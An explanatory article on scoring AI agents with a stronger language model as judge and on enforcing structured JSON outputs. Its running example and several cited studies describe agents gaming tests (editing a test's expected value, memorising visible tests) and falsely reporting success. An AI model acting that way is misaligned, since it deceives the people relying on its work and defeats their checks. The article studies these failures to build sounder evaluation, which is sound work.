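# Scoring AI agents with a stronger language model as judge and structured outputs

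## The judge, the agent's transcript and the score

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. At each step it may read files, run commands, search the web or change a database, and it uses the result to choose the next step. For most tasks, no simple program can measure how good the agent's work is, so developers often give the record of that work to a second language model, usually a stronger one, and ask it for a score. This method is called LLM-as-a-judge (an LLM is a large language model), and the second model is the judge. The judge normally answers in a format defined by a schema (a machine-readable description of the fields and their allowed values), so that ordinary software can collect and average thousands of scores.

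### What an agent leaves behind

A transcript is the full record of one run. Some papers call it a trajectory or a trace. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, it includes the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and all intermediate results. A tool call is the agent's request to software, such as a command to run tests, and the tool result is whatever the software sends back. A run usually ends with a final report, in which the agent tells the user what it did.

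Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

Suppose that a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop. A 10% discount on a basket worth 100.00 should give 90.00, but the code takes the discount off twice and gives 81.00. The shop has twelve tests (short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one), and one of them fails because of the bug. An invented transcript of the run might hold these eight entries:

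| Entry | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task | The checkout takes the discount off twice. Find the bug in `pricing.py` and fix it. |
| 2 | Tool call | Run all tests |
| 3 | Tool result | 11 passed, 1 failed: `test_discount` expected 90.00, got 81.00 |
| 4 | Tool call | Edit `test_pricing.py`: change the expected value from 90.00 to 81.00 |
| 5 | Tool result | File saved |
| 6 | Tool call | Run all tests |
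| 7 | Tool result | 12 passed |
| 8 | Final report | I fixed the double discount. All 12 tests pass. |

The judge has to score whether the agent did the task and whether its report is accurate. The agent did not do the task, since `pricing.py` is unchanged and the shop still charges 81.00. The report's first sentence is false, and the second, which is true, makes it easier to believe.

Either score can be high while the other is low. If the agent had admitted that it could not find the bug and had changed the test instead, it would still have failed the task, but its report would have been accurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a real session where the opposite happened. An agent correctly created and committed four new to-do files, but then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14,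 when the right total was 10.

The discount case is plausible. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them, 69% had overstated what the work achieved. In a similar but smaller case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, a developer asked for an item-by-item check of a feature. The agent answered that all ten tasks were in place, and the developer immediately replied with a database error about a missing column.

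Claims of success seem to need the most checking in an agent's report. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with their recorded actions. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but the pattern is what one would expect.

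*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often models tamper with tests by altering coding tasks so that no legitimate solution can pass. Any pass is therefore proof of cheating. Frontier models frequently passed, and the stronger ones generally cheated more.

### Why fixed checks fall short

The oldest way to grade a program's output automatically is exact match, which checks whether the output is identical to a stored correct answer. This works for a multiple-choice letter or a revenue figure, but not when many answers are acceptable. In the discount case, there are many correct ways to edit `pricing.py` and many ways to word an accurate report.

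Word-overlap metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, loosen the requirement by counting the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. They need a reference text, which an agent's run rarely has, and they measure wording more than meaning. For example, "I have not fixed the double discount" contains every word of "I fixed the double discount" in the same order but means the opposite.

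Code allows a better check because a grader can run it. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark built from real bug reports in Python projects, counts a solution as correct only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Anthropic calls such deterministic checks natural for coding agents, and they are fast, cheap and repeatable. But they don't show how the agent reached its solution. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists shortcuts that can lead to a passing test: looking up the original fix, reading leaked information about the patch, modifying the tests or the program that checks them, and fitting the code to the visible tests alone. In the discount case, all twelve tests pass, and a grader that runs them as the agent left them would record a success.

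A careful developer would restore the original test file before grading, or keep some tests hidden from the agent. *SpecBench* (2026) uses hidden tests to measure the reward hacking gap, Δ = s_val − s_test, where s_val is the agent's score on the visible tests and s_test is its score on the hidden ones. An agent that scored 100% on the visible tests and 70% on the hidden ones would have a gap of 30 points. One way to produce such a gap, observed in *SpecBench*, is to memorise the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the real program.

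In the discount case, hidden tests would show that the discount is still deducted twice, but that helps with only the first of the two scores. The second depends on whether the final report is a fair account of the run. Assessing that requires interpreting the report and checking whether the other entries in the transcript support it, which a test suite can't do. Evaluators therefore often use both tests and judges. Anthropic describes a common practice in which unit tests check that the code is correct and a language model with written criteria assesses its overall quality.

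### What the judge does instead

A judge reads the work and forms a verdict from instructions in ordinary language. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic arrangement as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the work under evaluation, C is everything else in the judge's prompt (the instructions, the marking criteria, perhaps a correct answer) and ŷ is the verdict. To score something new, a developer rewrites C without changing the model. The judge's only information about a particular run is in x and C, so if entry 4 were deleted from the transcript above, the rest would look like an honest repair.

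The verdict can take several forms. A **pointwise score** is a number for one piece of work on its own, such as 1 out of 5 for task completion. A **pairwise preference** is a choice of the better of two pieces of work, or a tie. A **pass/fail verdict** is a decision on whether the work meets a stated condition, such as the discount now being applied only once. FaithDetector, a tool that Yang and colleagues built to check work reports, gives pass/fail verdicts. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares them with the transcript and labels them faithful or unfaithful.

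*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the practical trade-offs between pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring. Comparing every pair among n systems takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments per task, so twenty agents need 190 comparisons but only twenty pointwise scores. Pointwise scores can miss small differences between two good answers, and they are likely to shift when the judge model changes. For agents, a preference also doesn't show whether the task was completed. If two agents both edited the test instead of fixing the bug, a judge can still prefer one of them.

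### Origin and spread

Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of the method. They had noticed that people clearly preferred chat assistants trained on human feedback, even though these assistants scored hardly any differently on standard benchmarks from the base models they were built on. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. They gathered about 3,000 votes on which answers were better from 58 human experts, most of them graduate students, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge the same comparisons.

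Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts on 85% of first-turn answers, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. This is the source of the common claim that a strong judge agrees with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree among themselves. Counting ties lowers the two figures to 66% and 63%. When the researchers showed GPT-4's verdicts to experts who had voted the other way, the experts called the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

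In the same year, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced *G-EVAL*, in which a judge model fills in a form. The prompt names a criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary, and the model writes out its own steps for assessing it before entering a score from 1 to 5. They tested the scores against human ratings of the same summaries using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.514 with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 0.165 to 0.205 for three versions of ROUGE, a metric based on counting words. GPT-4's scores were much closer to the human ratings than ROUGE's, but the match was still fairly loose.

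Both studies used short texts that a person can read in a minute or two. Neither required a judge to read through dozens of tool calls and decide whether the closing summary was true, so the 80% figure is evidence about chat answers, and applying it to agents would require a new test.

The method spread quickly anyway. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-technology conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a language model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against human ratings. Outside research, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented deployments in industry. They also reran MT-Bench with 21 judges, including leading models of spring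 2026, and the judges matched the human votes in 79% to 85% of the cases without ties. These raw figures include agreement by chance. According to OpenAI's *Trace grading*, developers can now build a grader in OpenAI's dashboard and apply it to recorded agent runs.

Judges' verdicts are also used in training. You et al. list providing reward signals for reinforcement learning and filtering synthetic training data among their uses. When a verdict serves as a reward, a judge that accepts an inaccurate report without checking it misstates the result and also rewards the model for writing such reports.

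### Chance, reliability and validity

A judge is a language model, and it writes its verdict one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how it picks. At temperature 1, the software samples at random using the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make it pick the more probable tokens more often, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one.

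Suppose the judge's probabilities for the task completion score in the discount case are 0.6 for "1", 0.3 for "2" and 0.1 for "4". At temperature 0 the score is 1. At temperature 1 the same transcript will get a 4 in about one run out of ten. Norman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

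Reliability is how far repeated scoring of the same work gives the same score. Validity is how far the score measures the quality it is named after. Suppose a judge considers only the final report, which says that the agent fixed the double discount and that all 12 tests pass, and gives 5 out of 5 for task completion in each of ten runs. Its reliability on this transcript is perfect, but its score is wrong every time because it measures how successful the report sounds. A second judge that reads all eight entries and returns a mixture of ones and twos is less reliable but far more valid. Averaging ten runs would smooth out the variation in the second judge's scores, but the first judge's average would still be five.

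Real judges can also be both repeatable and biased. Norman and colleagues had 21 judges compare pairs of answers repeatedly, with each pair shown in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also had the worst position bias: the share of wins for the answer shown first differed by 19 percentage points from the 50% expected of a judge unaffected by order.

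## Why a written verdict is hard to use as a measurement

Reliability and validity are properties of scores, and a judge that answers in prose does not always produce a score. It may write a careful assessment of an agent's run without including a number that software can extract.

People call a judge "verbose" for three different reasons: it writes long verdicts, it prefers long answers, or it reasons at length before a short verdict. A judge can have any one of these habits without the others, and mainly the first makes a score hard to extract. A judge that writes almost nothing can still prefer long answers. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored answers from 1 to 10 and had to reply with a single integer. Its average score was 5.84 for the original answers, 6.00 for wordier versions and 5.24 for shorter ones, though human raters found the rewritten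 answers about as good as the originals. More reasoning does not always help a judge. In *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges that use tools to check agents' work, GPT-5 mini judged better at medium reasoning effort than at low or high.

### How prose loses a number

To turn prose into data, developers write a parser, a program that searches the judge's text for the score. Suppose the judge in the discount case writes this:

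> The report is right that all 12 tests pass, but the agent changed the test and left `pricing.py` alone. I would put task completion between 1 and 2 out of 5.

A person can see that the score is very low. A parser that takes the first number records 12, and one that takes the last number records 5, the top mark. A parser that takes the first number between 1 and 5 records 1, which is reasonable but leaves out the judge's hedge. If the judge had written only that the agent did not do the task, none of these parsers would find a number.

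Very short outputs have the same problems, but less often. *Inside the Unfair Judge* tested seven judges with the single-integer instruction, and between 0.9% (GPT-4.1) and 2.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their outputs contained no usable score. Some gave a grade in words, such as "Score: high". Others gave a number off the scale, such as 0 or 11, or a hedge such as "7–8" or "around 7". In the rest, the judge reached its length limit before giving a score.

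Parsers can misread even a pass/fail verdict. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a parser searched each verdict for the word CORRECT before searching for INCORRECT. Because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the parser recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT, and a very small model appeared to have answered every trivia question correctly. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read some of its wrong answers.

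Shi and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an agent had to find a particular mathematics paper and rename it `answer.html`. The agent read 51 files and renamed none of them. The judge confirmed that `answer.html` did not exist and wrote that the agent had not created the required file, but the recorded verdict was PASS. They suspect that the judge ran out of tokens before giving its final verdict, or that the parser picked up an earlier statement.

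One response is to write more parsing rules. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026) tries six kinds of pattern in order, starting with a verdict in a box and ending with the last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. If one kind of pattern matches several times, it takes the last match, on the assumption that a model's final statement is its actual verdict. The parser in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) is much stricter. It rejects missing, ambiguous and conflicting verdicts, along with any output over 10,000 characters, and never infers a verdict from free text. *SLMJury*'s parser will presumably recover more verdicts but also misread more of them.

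### A second model as the reader

A language model would interpret "between 1 and 2 out of 5" better than a pattern search would, but a model that reads verdicts is itself a judge and makes its own errors.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) compares three such readers on analyses in which other models decided whether a piece of code had a security flaw. When an analysis had a clear verdict line, the readers nearly always agreed with it, with a median agreement of 99.9% for two of them and 96.8% for the third. The readers also returned an answer for almost all of the about 5,200 analyses with no verdict line, but the share each called "vulnerable" ranged from 44% to 57%. Using one of the readers lowered GPT-5.2's benchmark score from 0.111 to 0.064.

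So the readers were most dependable where a simple parser would have worked. Elsewhere they filled visible gaps in the data with guesses that look like any other verdict, which may be worse than leaving the gaps.

### Markers in free text

A partial solution is to let the judge write freely but require the verdict inside a distinctive marker, such as `[[5]]` for a score or `[[TRUE]]` for a pass. The parser then ignores everything outside the double brackets, including the numbers in phrases like "12 tests" and "out of 5". Double brackets are rare in prose but occur in code, so the parser could still extract the wrong text when the judge quotes an agent's commands.

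Parsing a verdict from a judge's written response can work very well. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The judge gave its verdict as a label in double brackets, and the parser took the last label it found. The parser could read a verdict in 16,996 of 17,000 calls.

Even when the prompt asks for a marker, the judge can leave it out, write two that conflict, or hit the length limit before writing it. Asking for only the marker would prevent most of these failures, but it can also change the verdicts. When Yorke asked for the label alone, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 41.6% of prompts, compared with 21.2% in a rerun of the original setup. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The shorter prompt also dropped other instructions, such as the one to look for errors, so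 the missing explanation may not be the only cause.

Some developers instead ask the judge for JSON, a standard text format made of named fields. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that judges in a JSON-based pipeline still produced outputs that software could not parse. Some judges also returned valid JSON with empty fields.

### A pilot that lost a quarter of its verdicts

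*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes a pilot in which parsing failed far more often. Two judges released in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, compared two models' answers to 80 prompts from an earlier version of Arena-Hard. Each judge compared every pair ten times in each order, for 1,600 calls per judge. The prompt called for a verdict of A, B or tie in ordinary text. The parser failed on about 24% of Gemini's verdicts and close to 0% of Claude's.

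The failures occurred when Gemini's explanation reached the output limit of 4,096 tokens before it gave the verdict, which came last. An explanation for this kind of comparison usually takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the overlong explanations to a known fault at temperature 0, in which a model repeats the same likely continuation until something stops it.

The pilot's settings made the fault more likely. Ayyagari had deliberately given Gemini a reasoning budget (a cap on the hidden reasoning before its visible output) of only 128 tokens, the lowest the platform allowed. The paper warns that this is not the model's default and that a standard budget would probably remove the problem. The 24% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Gemini's written verdicts fail in normal use, but it does show that one setting can ruin much of one judge's data and leave another's intact.

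Ayyagari then enforced the format through the platform, using a schema for Gemini and a forced tool call for Claude, and parsing failures fell to about zero for both. In the main study, which used four judges, at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were valid on every benchmark it completed. It isn't entirely clear why this worked so well. A repetition loop inside a JSON text field would still run to the limit and leave the JSON incomplete, so Ayyagari infers that enforcing the format also made such loops less likely.

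### How missing scores bias a result

Dropping the unreadable verdicts and averaging the rest can misstate an agent's pass rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and the parser can read the judge's verdict on 76 of them. If 57 of those are passes, the reported pass rate is 57/76, or 75%, whatever happened in the other 24 runs.

If the judge would have failed all of the other 24 runs, the true pass rate is 57/100, or 57%. If it would have passed all of them, the true rate is (57 + 24)/100, or 81%. The reported 75% is correct only if the judge would have passed exactly 18 of the 24.

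In general, let p be the pass rate among the readable verdicts and m the share that is missing. The true rate then lies between

p(1 − m) and p(1 − m) + m

The width of this range is m, the fraction of verdicts that are missing, however many runs there are. With 10,000 runs and 24% of the verdicts missing, the range is still 24 percentage points wide. For an average score on a scale from 1 to 5, the width is 4m, or 0.96 points here.

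Missing scores often don't fall at random, so dropping them can distort the results. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) examined five judges that scored an AI coach for dental hygiene students on seven qualities. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, failed to return 1.6% of its scores, but these gaps affected 10.4% of the responses. They were concentrated in two qualities, correctness and completeness, and in longer prompts. Running the missing items again at temperature 0 produced the same gaps.

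When a judge scores an agent, a longer prompt usually means a longer transcript, and the agent may well have struggled more in long runs. If only 6 of the 24 lost runs above deserved a pass, the true pass rate would be 63%, 12 points below the reported rate.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists, and 30 of its outputs did not parse. All 30 came from three of the fifteen questions, and for two of those questions no output parsed. With a pass mark of five items, the judge's pass/fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the answers it scored. Over all 210 answers, the figure is 85.2% if an unparsed output counts as a fail, and 79.5% if it counts as a wrong decision. The published data does not include the raw outputs, so it can't show whether the cause was truncation, formatting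 or refusal.

Comparisons also become less reliable, because each judge's or agent's average covers a different set of tasks. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges' verdicts change when the instructions are reworded, deals with this by recording verdicts, refusals and malformed outputs separately. Where some judges refused items, it repeats the comparison on the items that every judge answered. It also reports a worst-case figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement. Anyone comparing two agents could do the same, especially if one of them writes much longer transcripts.

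### Keeping the reasons without parsing them

One objection to replacing prose with a number is that it removes the diagnosis. A developer who sees only a score of 1 in the discount case can't tell whether the agent ran out of time, edited the wrong file or changed the test to hide the bug. Prose also helps people catch scoring mistakes. Shi and colleagues could recognise the wrongly recorded PASS because the judge's text contradicted it.

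This is a good reason to keep the prose, but it doesn't require anyone to extract the score from it. The judge can put its reasons in one field and its score in another, as in Ayyagari's schema, which has a free-text explanation and a verdict limited to A, B or tie. For the discount case, the output might be:

```json
{
  "explanation": "Changed the expected value in test_pricing.py. The shop still takes the discount off twice.",
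  "task_completion": 1
}
```

No calculation uses the explanation field, so a hedge or a stray "12 tests" in it cannot affect the average. The field should be short, because a long explanation could still use up the length limit.

Separate fields don't guarantee that the reasons and the score agree. In the study of security flaws, a modified version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b judged nearly everything "vulnerable". The three readers, who saw its full analyses, agreed with that verdict in only 63% to 66% of cases. A developer who stores both fields can at least look for such conflicts.

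## How a schema or tool call makes the judge return a number

A developer can get separate fields reliably by sending the model provider a schema along with the judge's prompt. The provider's software then blocks output that would break the schema. In the discount case, each score is either a whole number from 1 to 5 or "cannot tell", and no parser has to search for it.

### A schema for the coding agent

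The schema below uses JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON data. It asks for the two scores from the discount case.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "explanation": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "One or two sentences citing transcript entries"
    },
    "task_completion": {
      "anyOf": [{"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]}, {"type": "null"}],
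      "description": "1 = not done, 5 = fully done, null = cannot tell"
    },
    "report_accuracy": {
      "anyOf": [{"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]}, {"type": "null"}],
      "description": "1 = misleading, 5 = accurate, null = cannot tell"
    }
  },
  "required": ["explanation", "task_completion", "report_accuracy"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The first line, `"type": "object"`, makes the output a JSON object (a set of named fields inside braces), and `properties` describes each field. The `explanation` field is a string (ordinary text). Its description specifies one or two sentences, but the judge may write more, because the service can't enforce a maximum string length, according to *Structured outputs* in Anthropic's developer documentation. Anthropic also warns that requesting step-by-step thinking in a field may trigger a refusal, and recommends requesting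 a short explanation instead.

Each score field uses `anyOf`, so its value must match one of the options in the square brackets. The first option is an integer from the list after `enum`, which means the judge can't return 0, 11 or 3.5. The second is `null`, JSON's symbol for an empty value, which here means "cannot tell". The judge receives the descriptions, which explain the values, along with its other instructions.

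The `required` line lists the fields that every output must contain. If the judge can't determine a score, it must still include the field and set it to `null`, so the developer can distinguish a deliberate "cannot tell" from a lost score. The last line, `"additionalProperties": false`, rules out fields the developer didn't define, such as an `overall_score`.

A judge that has read all eight entries of the transcript should return something like this:

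```json
{
  "explanation": "Entry 4 changes the expected value in the test. No entry edits pricing.py, so the reported fix never happened.",
  "task_completion": 1,
  "report_accuracy": 1
}
```

The judge writes the fields one after another, so here it gives its reasons before its scores. Providers don't always keep the developer's order. Anthropic puts required fields ahead of optional ones, so leaving `explanation` out of `required` would move it to the end. According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, fields come out alphabetically, required ones first, unless the developer sets an order or uses the Python library. Alphabetical order would put a field called `grade` before one called `reason`.

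Without a `null` option, the judge has to pick a number even when the transcript is incomplete or the question doesn't apply. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that a model always tries to follow the schema, which can make it invent values when the input doesn't fit. Google Cloud recommends fields that can be null for the same reason.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) is a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. For most problems, a judge scores the answer from 0 to 1 on several separate criteria, and its instructions are to return 0.0 if it lacks the information to decide. The benchmark multiplies each score by the judge's reported confidence, but a zero stays zero. Suppose an answer meets four of six criteria and the judge can't assess the other two. Counting those two as zeros gives 4/6, or 67%, while leaving them out gives 4/4, or 100%. Neither percentage is obviously right, but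 if the judge returned `null` for the criteria it couldn't assess, a developer could report both.

### How the software blocks invalid tokens

The technique behind an enforced schema is schema-constrained decoding. It has four steps:

1. Before the judge writes anything, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every valid output.
2. At each point in the output, the software uses the grammar and the text so far to find the tokens that could come next.
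3. It masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then picks a token in the usual way.

Let p(t) be the model's probability for token t, and let A be the set of tokens that the grammar allows at that point. The new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u) if t is in A, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all tokens u in A.

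Take a simpler schema with one field, `score`, which must be an integer from 1 to 5. After `"score":` the model gives 4, 3 and 5 probabilities of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10. The other 0.30 is on invalid tokens, such as the quotation mark that would begin "high". The valid tokens add up to 0.70, so the software divides each of their probabilities by 0.70. The last column of this table shows the result if the schema also allowed `null` and 0.12 of the 0.30 was on that token:

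| Next token | Before masking | Only 1–5 allowed | 1–5 or `null` allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| `null` | 0.12 | 0 | 0.15 |
| All others | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Masking doesn't change the ratios between the valid tokens, so 4 is 1.4 times as likely as 3 both before and after. But the final score doesn't show that the model had put 30% of its probability on something other than a score. If the schema allows `null`, the developer can see some of that doubt, because about one run in seven at temperature 1 would return "cannot tell".

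Masking also works on one token at a time, which can change the judge's answer. Suppose a judge would have written 3.5 as the three tokens "3", "." and "5". The grammar allows the "3" but blocks the decimal point, so the recorded score is 3, with no check of whether 4 would be as good.

Constraining a model's output to a schema can add little computing time. Chavan (2026) compared two open-source tools, XGrammar and Outlines, on five small models in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*. XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema on average and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%. Anthropic stores a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so a developer who scores thousands of transcripts with one schema will rarely notice the compilation delay.

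### Four ways to ask for JSON

Developers use the term "structured output" loosely for four methods with different guarantees. The last column gives an output that each method could still let through in the discount case:

| Method | What the service enforces | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for JSON in the prompt | Nothing | `Task completion: 1 or 2` |
| JSON mode | Valid JSON | `{"rating": "low"}` |
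| Strict schema enforcement | The fields, types and listed values in the schema | Both scores present and valid, but both 5 |
| Forced tool call | A call to the named tool | `"task_completion": "1/5"`, unless the tool also has strict enforcement |

JSON mode is older and weaker than a strict schema, which OpenAI recommends wherever the model supports one. OpenAI's JSON mode also needs an explicit instruction to write JSON, because without one the model may produce blank space until it reaches the length limit. On Google Cloud, requesting JSON without a schema is only a strong hint to the model and carries a small risk of malformed output.

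OpenAI introduced strict schemas in 2024. Its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a new version of GPT-4o followed complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4 model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the models were different and OpenAI had also trained the newer one to understand schemas better.

A tool definition consists of a name, a description and a schema for the tool's arguments (the values that the model fills in when it calls the tool). An agent calls a tool to take an action, but a judge can call one just to report its scores. The developer defines a tool called `submit_scores`, requires the judge to call it, and reads the scores from the arguments without having to run a function. Ayyagari forced the Claude judges to call a tool like this, named `submit_pairwise_verdict`.

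Forcing the call makes the judge use a particular tool, and strict enforcement ensures that the arguments match the schema, so a developer who wants both guarantees has to turn on both settings. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the service forces a call by starting the model's reply for it, so the model can't write an explanation first, even if the prompt asks for one. The judge's reasons therefore need their own field in the arguments. Forced calls also don't work with hidden reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking.

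According to Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook*, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts forced tool calls, but Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 return an error. For those models, Anthropic suggests naming the tool in the prompt and leaving the call optional, making the tool strict, or using a schema for the whole reply. When the call is optional, the model may answer in prose instead. A schema for the whole reply therefore seems the better default for a strong Claude judge.

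### Where the providers differ

All three large providers can enforce a schema, but they support different parts of JSON Schema:

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| `minimum` and `maximum` | Supports them, except on fine-tuned models | Returns an error | Supports them |
| `enum` with integers | Supports it | Supports it | Supports only strings |
| "Cannot tell" | `null` as an alternative type | `null` as an alternative type | A `nullable` setting |
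| Unsupported constraints | Returns an error | Returns an error | Ignores them |

The example schema works with OpenAI and Anthropic. For Google Cloud, the developer could replace the list with an integer with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 5. A list of strings, from `"1"` to `"5"` plus `"cannot_tell"`, works with all three providers, and ordinary code can then convert the scores to numbers. Using strings also avoids Anthropic's limit of 16 fields with alternative types per request, which a marking scheme with twenty criteria, each with a `null` option, would exceed.

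Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of strings listed in a schema, so a judge allowed to answer "Cannot tell" might return "Cannot Tell". Code that looks for an exact match would then treat a valid answer as an error. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing these strings.

If Google Cloud ignores an unsupported constraint, the request succeeds and the developer may believe that the limit applies, which is worse than getting an error message. Anthropic's software library can have a similar effect because, as Anthropic explains, it includes a helper that moves unsupported constraints into the field descriptions. The judge can then read that the maximum is 5 and still return 7.

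Google also offers its models through the Gemini API, which has its own rules. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for `minimum`, `maximum` and `null`, and for keeping fields in the schema's order from Gemini 2.5 onwards. The code examples in *Structured outputs*, the API's current guide, check the output against the schema again after it arrives. This is sensible with any provider because it takes almost no extra work and catches ignored limits and incomplete outputs.

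### Refusals and incomplete outputs

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe two situations in which the output may not match the schema, one of which is a refusal on safety grounds. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate `refusal` field, while Anthropic gives `refusal` as the reason the model stopped and still charges the developer for the tokens. Anthropic also counts the request as successful, so code that checks only for success will miss the refusal.

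The other is the length limit, which can cut off the JSON before either score appears. Anthropic marks such responses with the stop reason `max_tokens` and recommends retrying with a higher limit, while OpenAI marks them as incomplete.

Dropping the judge's refusals can bias an average, just as dropping unreadable verdicts can. For example, the judge is more likely to refuse to score a transcript in which an agent tries to break into a server than one about a shop discount.

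Even with an enforced format, Ayyagari's software kept a text parser as a fallback, tested each judge's format before a run, and stopped the study if more than 1% of the verdicts in a rerun failed to parse. For the discount case, the code should first check why the judge stopped, then check the output against the schema. It should also keep "cannot tell" separate from refusals and incomplete outputs.

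### Valid form and wrong content

Schema enforcement makes a score readable, but it doesn't check whether the score is right. A judge could give the discount case 5 for task completion and 5 for report accuracy, with the explanation "All 12 tests pass", and still satisfy the schema.

Output can match a schema and still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and asked for the answer as JSON. The texts included encyclopedia passages, scanned documents converted to text and meeting transcripts. Overall, every model produced valid JSON that matched the schema more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the individual values right. GPT-5.4 matched the schema 99.3% of the time and got 79.8% of the values right. In one meeting transcript, the target customers for a new product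 were 15 to 35 years old, but a model returned "25 to 35".

These percentages don't estimate how often a judge's scores are wrong. The models were extracting facts, with reasoning switched off where possible, and a value had to match exactly, so "United States" counted as wrong if the answer was "American". Invalid outputs also received zero for all their values, but GPT-5.4 produced so few that they explain very little of the gap.

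The main test put the schema in the prompt without enforcing it. In a smaller test on 115 meeting transcripts, Singh and colleagues turned enforcement on for three models. The share of valid outputs rose by almost ten percentage points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The reason for the drop is unclear, though the limit of 2,048 output tokens may have cut some answers short. The share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points, with the largest gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of that gain came from fewer invalid outputs, since about 28% of the values in its valid outputs were correct with or without enforcement.

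Chavan's study of small models suggests that enforcement can fix invalid outputs. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) each did 14 tasks. Without enforcement, they produced valid outputs for 11 to 14 of the tasks. With either enforcement tool, all five produced valid outputs every time.

Enforcement also improved some of the content. Two models had written prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and enforcement corrected all of them. But in another task, which required a web search and an email, the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, called only the search tool with or without enforcement. The output was still valid because the schema required at least one call, not both.

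Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and received full marks, but the body of its email was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". A judge could likewise fill a required explanation field with a sentence such as "The agent completed the task as requested", which would be valid but give the developer no information.

### Does a fixed format make a judge less biased?

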